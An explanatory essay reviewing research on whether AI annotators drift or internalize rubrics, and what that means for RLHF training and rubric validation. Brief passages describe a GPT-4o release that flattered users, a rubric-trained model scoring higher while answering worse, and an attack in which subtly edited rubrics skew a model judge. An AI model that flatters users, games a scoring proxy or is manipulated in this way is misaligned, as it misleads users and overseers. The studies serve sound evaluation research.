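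Zhang and colleagues estimated scientists' priorities by calculating how strongly each of eight criteria predicted the overall score in each survey. They found no significant change in these weights and concluded that scientists' priorities are stable while their scores shift. That may be right, but the weights are group averages. If some researchers came to care more about originality and others less, the changes could cancel out. Participants also spent only 20 to 30 minutes on each survey, far too little to compare with months of annotation.

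The study is still a useful model for research on annotators because it shows how a single repeated item can help detect drift. Between the surveys, Zhang and colleagues tuned their AI system to the first set of ratings. The AI's ideas then scored 0.29 points higher, but the score for the repeated idea, which had not changed, rose by 0.44 points. After correction for that rise, the AI's ideas scored 0.16 points lower, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. Without the repeated idea, the researchers would have credited the system with a gain that may have come from the raters.

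### A month of practice with definitions

Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to annotators' actual work in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*. Their 25 annotators, who included psychologists, teachers, parents and teenagers, looked for 20 defined techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues. Over about four weeks, each person labeled 30 texts, then about 175 others, and then the first 30 again.

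On average, annotators kept 65% of their original technique labels the second time. They used almost the same total number of labels (1,821 and 1,816) but distributed them differently. They used the broad category "liking" a quarter less often and replaced "gratitude" with "give to take" ten times. Markiewicz and colleagues interpret this as a move from broad, intuitive categories to more specific ones. Random inconsistency would not favor specific labels, so annotators had probably learned from the definitions or from practice.

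It is less clear that the annotators had adopted a common standard. If the definitions had replaced their own ideas, they should have agreed more with one another, but agreement rose only from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the rise was not statistically significant. The annotators did become more confident, so each might have settled into their own reading of the definitions.

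The interviews also produced a rare report of paid annotation carrying over into ordinary life. Some of the five annotators interviewed said they had begun to notice manipulation spontaneously in everyday conversation, and some had discussed the techniques with their children or peers. The work changed what they noticed and gave them names for it, but they presumably disliked manipulation before the project.

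The annotators also had a training session before they started and a calibration session after the first 30 texts. No comparison group read the same dialogues without definitions. The change may therefore be due as much to the sessions, or to seeing the texts twice, as to the weeks of labeling.

### Inconsistent ratings in AI feedback

Some people who rate AI outputs are much less consistent than the exam markers' averages would suggest. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which one person had rated two very similar items. They used two public datasets, PRISM, which contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, which contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful a request to a chatbot is. They found the similar pairs using software that represents the meaning of a text as numbers.

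In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (20%) differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) did. The PluriHarms figure is inflated because it comes from seven pairs of requests, each rated by many people, and only three of those pairs meant the same thing. In the other four, one request was more harmful, so a careful annotator should have scored them differently. For the three equivalent pairs of requests, 29% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and a 0 to a reworded request for much the same help.

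Ghafouri and colleagues then took 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person had given different scores to identical answers to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. They classified 57% of these cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no real opinion but answers because the task demands it. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when surveyed on the same political questions months apart. A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so it can differ from one occasion to the next.

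One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, because a routine greeting gives people little to have an opinion about. Another participant scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, which they call a constructed preference because such an answer can reasonably seem balanced one day and evasive another.

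These percentages describe only the 44 cases the researchers chose for their inconsistency, not PRISM as a whole. A dataset with very few non-attitudes could produce the same result. The researchers also relied heavily on an item's content to categorize it, so it is unsurprising that they classified every inconsistent rating of generic content as a non-attitude. The person who scored the greeting might have had a reason for each score, such as having just seen a friendlier greeting.

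Ghafouri and colleagues report how far apart the repeated ratings were, but not whether people's later ratings tended to move in one direction, so the differences don't establish drift. Their results mainly show how much ordinary variation a study would have to distinguish from drift.

That variation could be mistaken for a change in severity. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. If so, annotators who became less consistent over time would also seem to become more lenient. But the gap may have a simpler explanation, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

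### How often do people repeat a choice?

Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. They chose the answer they would prefer to receive, without a rubric. Three days later, ten of the participants repeated 75 of the comparisons.

They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. They preferred it again 74% of the time when they had first called it "much better," and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better." With so few comparisons, the true overall figure could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%. Participants could also call the answers about equal, so some of the mismatches may have been ties rather than reversals.

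Even so, 68% is compatible with no change in anyone's preferences. Suppose a person has a steady preference for answer A that leads her to choose it 80% of the time. She will choose A on both occasions with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and B on both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so she will match her earlier choice 68% of the time. An annotator who reverses a third of her choices after six months may therefore have the same preferences as before.

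Some judgments are much steadier. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate, on a five-point scale, how similar two chatbot answers were. When they later saw some of the same pairs in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. People can check similarity against the text, while a preference also depends on what they want at the time.

Even experts can be inconsistent when asked only about their own reaction. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two experienced researchers labeled uses of a common phrase in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate. When each relabeled 80 hidden repeats, one kept 61 of the original labels and the other kept 67. One of the researchers called 5.6% of the uses annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another. That researcher may have lost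 patience with the phrase, or the batches may have differed. Zamaraeva and colleagues point out that a category's frequency in a sample can affect how readily people apply it. Similarly, an annotator who sees fewer bad answers as chatbots improve could start to count smaller faults as serious.

### Drift from tiredness and strain

Annotators can also drift on tasks that have nothing to do with values. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) analyzed a dataset in which people sorted small pictures into ten categories, such as frogs and trucks. Nine annotators who had passed the attention checks became less accurate during a session, though their understanding of the categories hadn't changed. Their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves. Mou and colleagues chose these nine because their accuracy had fallen, so the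 result doesn't show how common such declines are.

Tiredness of this kind should mostly make annotators less consistent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that longer strain could also push preferences in a particular direction. They describe an annotator's state as her current mood, attention and ability to regulate her emotions, and add it to the usual preference model:

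P(A over B in state s) = σ( r(A in state s) − r(B in state s) )

A reward model learns the average over all the states in which people made their judgments. For example, annotators might choose a reassuring answer over a more measured one 50% of the time when rested and 80% of the time under strain. If they made 30% of their judgments under strain, they would choose the reassuring answer 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 80% = 59% of the time overall. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions would not remove the extra 9 points over the rested rate.

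This is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no data from annotators. They propose auditing the outputs of publicly available models for signs of such a bias. A model could have a reassuring style for many other reasons, so the audit could at best make the hypothesis more plausible. Developers could test it more directly by having annotators repeat some judgments after a holiday, because rest should weaken a preference that comes from strain but not one that comes from a changed standard.

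The records needed to study drift are mostly missing. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets often include the time of each judgment and sometimes an annotator identifier, but they usually leave out what the annotator had seen earlier, how long she had been working and when she took breaks.

### Why these ratings can't isolate a rubric's effect

Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the same person rarely rates an output twice in the more widely used datasets. Without repeats, researchers have to compare an annotator's early judgments with later judgments of different answers, and much else will have changed by then.

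The main difficulty is that the answers change between rounds of rating. A developer collects new judgments because it has a new model, and that model makes different mistakes. Suppose early answers often contained factual errors and later ones rarely do. In most later pairs, A and B will then be about equally accurate. The preference model multiplies the difference in accuracy by its weight, so accuracy will contribute almost nothing, whatever the weight. The annotator's choices will depend on clarity, tone and length, and she may seem to have stopped caring about accuracy.

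Developers may also revise their guidelines as models improve. Suppose the new guidelines tell annotators to penalize long answers, and annotators start choosing shorter ones in the same month that a more concise model arrives. Researchers can't tell from those choices alone how much of the change came from the instruction, the new model or the annotators' own taste. Repeating old pairs keeps the answers the same, but annotators would still judge them under the new guidelines unless someone asked for their personal opinion.

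The repeat studies also did not compare people who had used a rubric with similar people who had not, so they can't show how much change the rubric caused. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the same eight criteria, Markiewicz and colleagues gave everyone the same 20 definitions, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used no rubric.

### Can a rubric reshape an unstable preference?

If many people lack firm preferences about chatbot answers, a rubric might have a larger effect on them. Someone who forms a preference on the spot uses the considerations that come to mind, and after months of scoring, the rubric's criteria would come to mind first. After working with a rubric that rewards neutrality, the PRISM participant who wavered over the answer about Kanye West might see such answers as balanced every time, without having given up a conviction.

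On the other hand, a rubric can't change an opinion that an annotator doesn't have. She may apply the rubric at work and go back to answering almost at random when nobody asks her to use it. People who improvise their judgments may also be swayed as easily by the next project's rubric, or by a news story, as they were by the last rubric, and an influence that any new context can replace is hardly a change in values.

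Researchers could tell these outcomes apart by measuring how consistently annotators judge answers without the rubric, before and after rubric work, and which answers they favor. If an annotator repeats her own choices 60% of the time before the work and 85% afterward, mostly choosing the answers the rubric favors, the work has probably given her a standard she didn't have before. This would fit Nguyen's description of people whose values are still forming. If she still repeats her choices only 60% of the time, the rubric has had little lasting effect on her judgments.

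## What would follow for AI training if annotators did internalize rubrics?

Whether internalized rubrics would be a problem depends on what developers want from annotators. A company that wants its own policy applied consistently might be glad if annotators came to believe in it, but one that is paying to learn what the public thinks would lose that information.

### Three roles for annotators

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. Under the extension model, annotators apply the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time to decide. Under the evidence model, they supply independent evidence about facts, such as whether a dosage is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether people find a phrase offensive. Under the authority model, they have some right to decide how the system behaves, because they represent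 the wider population.

Internalization is most useful under the extension model, which Coyne thinks InstructGPT's developers followed. On Kelman's account, people apply an internalized standard even when nobody is watching, so developers could check their annotators less. But developers don't always write down everything they want. Whoever wrote the rubric in the emailing example would probably have been glad to hear about answer B's remark. An annotator who had internalized the developers' aims might point it out, but one who had internalized only the three listed criteria would not.

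Under the evidence model, annotators' judgments are useful partly because their mistakes differ. If five annotators each pick the more accurate answer 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If they have all absorbed the same rubric and always choose alike, the majority is right only 70% of the time. A good rubric could make up for this by making each annotator more accurate. If learning it raised each person's accuracy to 85%, five identical votes would be slightly more reliable than five independent votes at 70%.

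Evidence about a community's views is easier to spoil. An annotator who has adopted a company's idea of offensive language can no longer represent her community by reporting her own reaction. She might still be able to say what most people would find offensive, but that is a different question from what offends her.

Under the authority model, internalization raises a problem of legitimacy. Coyne argues that annotators can have authority only as a random or representative group whose role the developers have accepted. Developers undermine that authority if they select people for agreeing with them or overrule those who don't. Internalization could have the same effect less visibly, because annotators would sincerely vote for the developer's view. Coyne also warns of "responsibility laundering," in which a company seems to hand decisions to others while keeping control. If annotators internalized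 its rubric, this could happen without anyone intending it.

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked over 1,000 people how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, a document describing the behavior it wants. The participants largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements. Their agreement would have meant much less if they had spent the previous year scoring answers against the Spec. A view can be legitimate even if others influenced it, as they influence everyone's opinions, but it matters whether people heard alternatives and were free to reject the standard.

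Coyne recommends separate annotation processes for different qualities. For example, he would generally leave a chatbot's tone to its developers but seek democratic input on political controversies. Internalizing a rubric could therefore be welcome in one part of a project and harmful in another.

### For and against a shared standard

Developers have good reasons to want a shared standard. Buyl and colleagues compare annotators to judges, who also apply broad principles to unforeseen cases. But legal precedents develop slowly, which leaves time for review and correction. An annotator usually records a choice without a reason, and a model trained on such choices can repeat them in millions of conversations. People can read, criticize and change a written rubric, which they can't do with the private tastes of several hundred contractors.

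Annotators who believe in a rubric may also follow it more faithfully. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) treats the annotators' choices that Buyl and colleagues called arbitrary as a sign that the principles people enforce can differ from the written ones. Those annotators had never seen the principles, but the possibility of such a difference is still a reason to want annotators who understand and accept the written standard.

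The main argument against internalizing rubrics is that independent judgments can reveal what a rubric has missed. For *JudgmentBench*, researchers had a language model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality, which gave them a standard independent of both rubric scores and preferences. Lawyers who compared two documents directly chose the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores favored it 54.2% of the time, with chance at 50%. Length may explain much of this advantage, but if the lawyers had internalized the rubrics, their direct choices might have become about as poor as the scores. The two methods would then have agreed, giving researchers no reason to suspect the rubrics.

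Training can make such omissions much worse. In one medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the trained model won on 85.8% of prompts when the judges had the rubric, but the original model won on 78.4% when the judges didn't have it. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics they analyzed rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% concerned errors or unwanted content.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal. Training raised a small model's score on detailed medical rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text. A language model did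 the scoring, but it could detect the damage only because it used criteria that the training had not targeted. Annotators' free judgments can also reveal such damage, as long as the rubric hasn't reshaped them.

An incident at OpenAI suggests that knowing a written standard well doesn't always stop people from noticing problems. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers felt that a new version of GPT-4o was slightly off. The company released it anyway because its metrics and user tests looked good, then withdrew it because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI describes the people who do this testing as having "internalized the Model Spec." The Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so knowing it may have helped them notice the problem. But the Spec is much broader than a rubric with a few scored criteria, and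 OpenAI didn't test whether it had changed anyone's values.

### Circular validation

Developers often check a rubric by testing whether the answers it scores higher are the ones people prefer overall. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared 5,651 pairs of research reports. A model trained to write rubrics matched the experts' preferences in 65.68% of test pairs, not far below the 71.4% rate at which two experts agreed with each other. Such a test would be less informative if the experts had learned their preferences from the rubric, because the developer would be partly comparing the rubric with itself.

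*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a similar problem in medicine called incorporation bias, in which a test looks more accurate than it is because its own result forms part of the standard used to judge it. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, report a related case involving software that detects inflammation around the roots of teeth. One commercial product found 92.3% of the cases that human readers found on the same X-ray images, but only 47.9% of those found on independent three-dimensional scans. The readers had missed many of the same lesions as the software because those lesions barely show on an ordinary X-ray. Annotators could similarly agree with a rubric because they overlook what it leaves out.

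People's approval of a rubric after they have seen it is even weaker evidence. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders wrote their own rubrics and scored answers before seeing automated rubrics. Their scores correlated at 0.54 with the automated scores, close to the graders' agreement with each other. Yet when they saw the automated rubrics, they rated them acceptable or mainly acceptable in every completed judgment. "Acceptable" is a low bar, and the graders may not have changed their minds. But a developer who had asked only for approval would have learned little about where the standards differed.

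### What a 14-point gap could mean

Suppose a developer asks annotators to compare pairs of answers without using the rubric. New annotators choose the answer with the higher rubric score 68% of the time, while those who have used the rubric for a year choose it 82% of the time. These figures are invented, but any developer could collect real ones. If the developer tests the rubric only on experienced annotators, it will match their judgments 14 percentage points more often than it matches those of new annotators.

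Capture could explain the gap, but so could greater skill. Suppose that in 28% of the pairs, the rubric favors one response because the other contains a factual error that newcomers can't spot. Newcomers would guess, and agree with the rubric on half of those pairs. Experienced annotators who spot every error would agree with it on all of them, which would add 14 points to their overall agreement rate without any change in what they value.

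Selective turnover could also produce the gap. Imagine that half of all recruits naturally side with the rubric 88% of the time and the other half 48% of the time, for an average of 68%. If people in the second group quit or lose their jobs more often, until they make up only 15% of the team, the average rises to 0.85 × 88% + 0.15 × 48% = 82%, even though no individual has changed.

| Explanation | Long-serving annotators' agreement on their first day | Pairs in which agreement later rises |
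|---|---|---|
| Capture | About 68% | Those in which the rubric omits something people value, even after someone points it out |
| Skill | About 68% | Those with an error that can be checked |
| Turnover | About 82% | None |

All three would probably contribute. Suppose the developer kept everyone's first-day judgments and finds that the annotators who stayed for the year agreed with the rubric 73% of the time at the start. Turnover then accounts for 5 of the 14 points. A comparable group that also started at 73% worked the same hours without a rubric and rose to 77%, so practice accounts for another 4. The remaining 5 points are the rubric's effect, but some of that may be skill, because a rubric can teach people to look for errors. If the developer marks the errors for everyone and the 5-point difference remains, capture becomes the more likely explanation.

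Which figure to trust depends on what causes the gap between experienced annotators and newcomers. If the cause is skill, the experienced annotators' 82% is the better test of the rubric, because they can see what newcomers miss. If the cause is capture, meaning that experienced annotators have internalized the rubric, the newcomers' 68% is the better test. If the cause is turnover, 68% is also closer to what a wider population would prefer.

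Circular validation could also keep a better rubric from replacing a worse one. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* describes simulations that compared two medical tests using an imperfect standard. The estimated difference in accuracy was badly wrong only when one test's errors closely matched the standard's and the other test's did not. Captured annotators would create this situation because they would tend to make the same errors as the rubric they had used. Suppose a new rubric that rewards insight matches newcomers' choices 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the old rubric, but matches long-serving annotators' choices 70% of the time, compared with 82% for the old one. A developer that consulted only its long-serving annotators would keep the old rubric.

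### Safeguards and their costs

Developers could use new annotators to validate a rubric. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) did something similar at OpenAI in *CoVal*. About 1,000 participants helped write and rate criteria for answers to sensitive questions. Later, 685 of them and 297 people who had never seen the criteria ranked new answers. In both groups, people preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time. The result is reassuring, but participants had worked on at most 20 prompts in the original study, so it provides little evidence about the effects of months of practice. New annotators also cost money to recruit, may miss errors, and may have absorbed another company's rubric in an earlier job.

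Collecting free judgments before training would let developers compare each annotator's later judgments with her earlier ones. At about two minutes each, roughly the lawyers' pace in *JudgmentBench*, 50 comparisons would take each annotator 100 minutes, or about 67 hours in total for a team of 40. The developer would also have to keep the records of people who leave, which raises privacy questions. This safeguard is probably the most worthwhile for the effort, because developers can't go back and collect these judgments after training.

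An open field for qualities the rubric doesn't score would let an annotator record that answer B saved the user some work. Hitzig and colleagues had participants rank answers before seeing any criteria, then let them add criteria of their own. Some wrote only "+1" or "I like this," and others contradicted themselves, so the researchers had to filter the results. They also made a shorter version with about four criteria per prompt, which they say often reflects participants' dominant views. This version could omit an unusual but important observation. An open field also helps little if annotators no longer notice what the rubric omits, though prompts for reflection like those in reflexive annotating might help.

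Rotating annotators between rubrics would give them less practice with any single set of weights. They would need more training, and their scores would probably be less consistent after each change. Rotation would also do little good if the rubrics shared a gap. An annotator whose rubrics all rewarded completeness and ignored brevity might come to favor long answers, just as she would with only one.

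If one item in 20 is a hidden repeat, the developer gets 5% fewer new judgments for the same budget. Some annotators will remember the repeated items. The developer also has to ask annotators for a personal opinion, rather than a rubric score, on at least some of the repeats.

Developers can also reduce the harm by improving the rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* grouped the same medical criteria so that an answer earned credit only if it met every criterion in a group. This recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Annotators who internalized a better rubric would do less damage, but developers would still need independent judgments to know that the rubric was better.

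### Model judges and reworded rubrics

Developers might avoid the problem by replacing annotators with model judges, but changes to a rubric can affect a model's judgments too. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, tested whether small edits to a rubric could shift a model judge's preferences without lowering its score on the usual validation data. On a different set of questions about harmlessness, the judge's agreement with human labels fell from 82.6% to 54.7%. The largest drop for helpfulness was 9.5 percentage points. The researchers selected edits that caused such shifts, so ordinary revisions would probably do less harm. But the edits were hard to recognize as harmful, and human reviewers tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals.

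The experiment by Ding and colleagues isn't evidence that rubrics change people's values. They kept the judge's parameters fixed and changed only the text it received, so restoring the original rubric would restore its earlier preferences. The experiment resembles those in which people received different definitions of hate speech or media bias, and it doesn't test whether a rubric's effect persists after the rubric is removed.

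People can be as sensitive as model judges to a poor rubric while they are using it. For *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced evaluators each judged 100 pairs of answers. They chose the correct answer 92% of the time with rubrics written by people, but only 61% of the time with rubrics written by a model. A model judge's accuracy fell from 83% to 54%. With only two people, the similar drops may be a coincidence. Neither evaluator was asked which answers they preferred without a rubric.

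A closer parallel to internalization arises when developers change a model's parameters through training. Ding and colleagues trained models on the labels that the judge produced with the edited rubrics. Those models gave worse answers even though no rubric was present when they answered. Mahmoud and colleagues measured a similar effect directly, by comparing how likely a model is to write the same answer with and without the rubric in front of it:

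gap = average of [ log P(answer | request) − log P(answer | request and rubric) ]

The researchers sampled the answers with the rubric present and averaged the gap over each answer's tokens, or pieces of words. A gap of zero would mean that the model was just as likely to write those answers without the rubric. During training, the gap tended to move towards zero as a stronger panel of judges rated the answers more highly.

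Researchers can cleanly compare a model's judgments with and without a rubric because they can run the same saved version both ways, whereas an annotator can't forget a rubric once they've learned it. But even a copy that was never trained on the rubric may not be free of rubrics' influence. Developers often train such models on human preferences, so if rubrics had already reshaped the annotators who supplied those preferences, the model could have the same blind spots.
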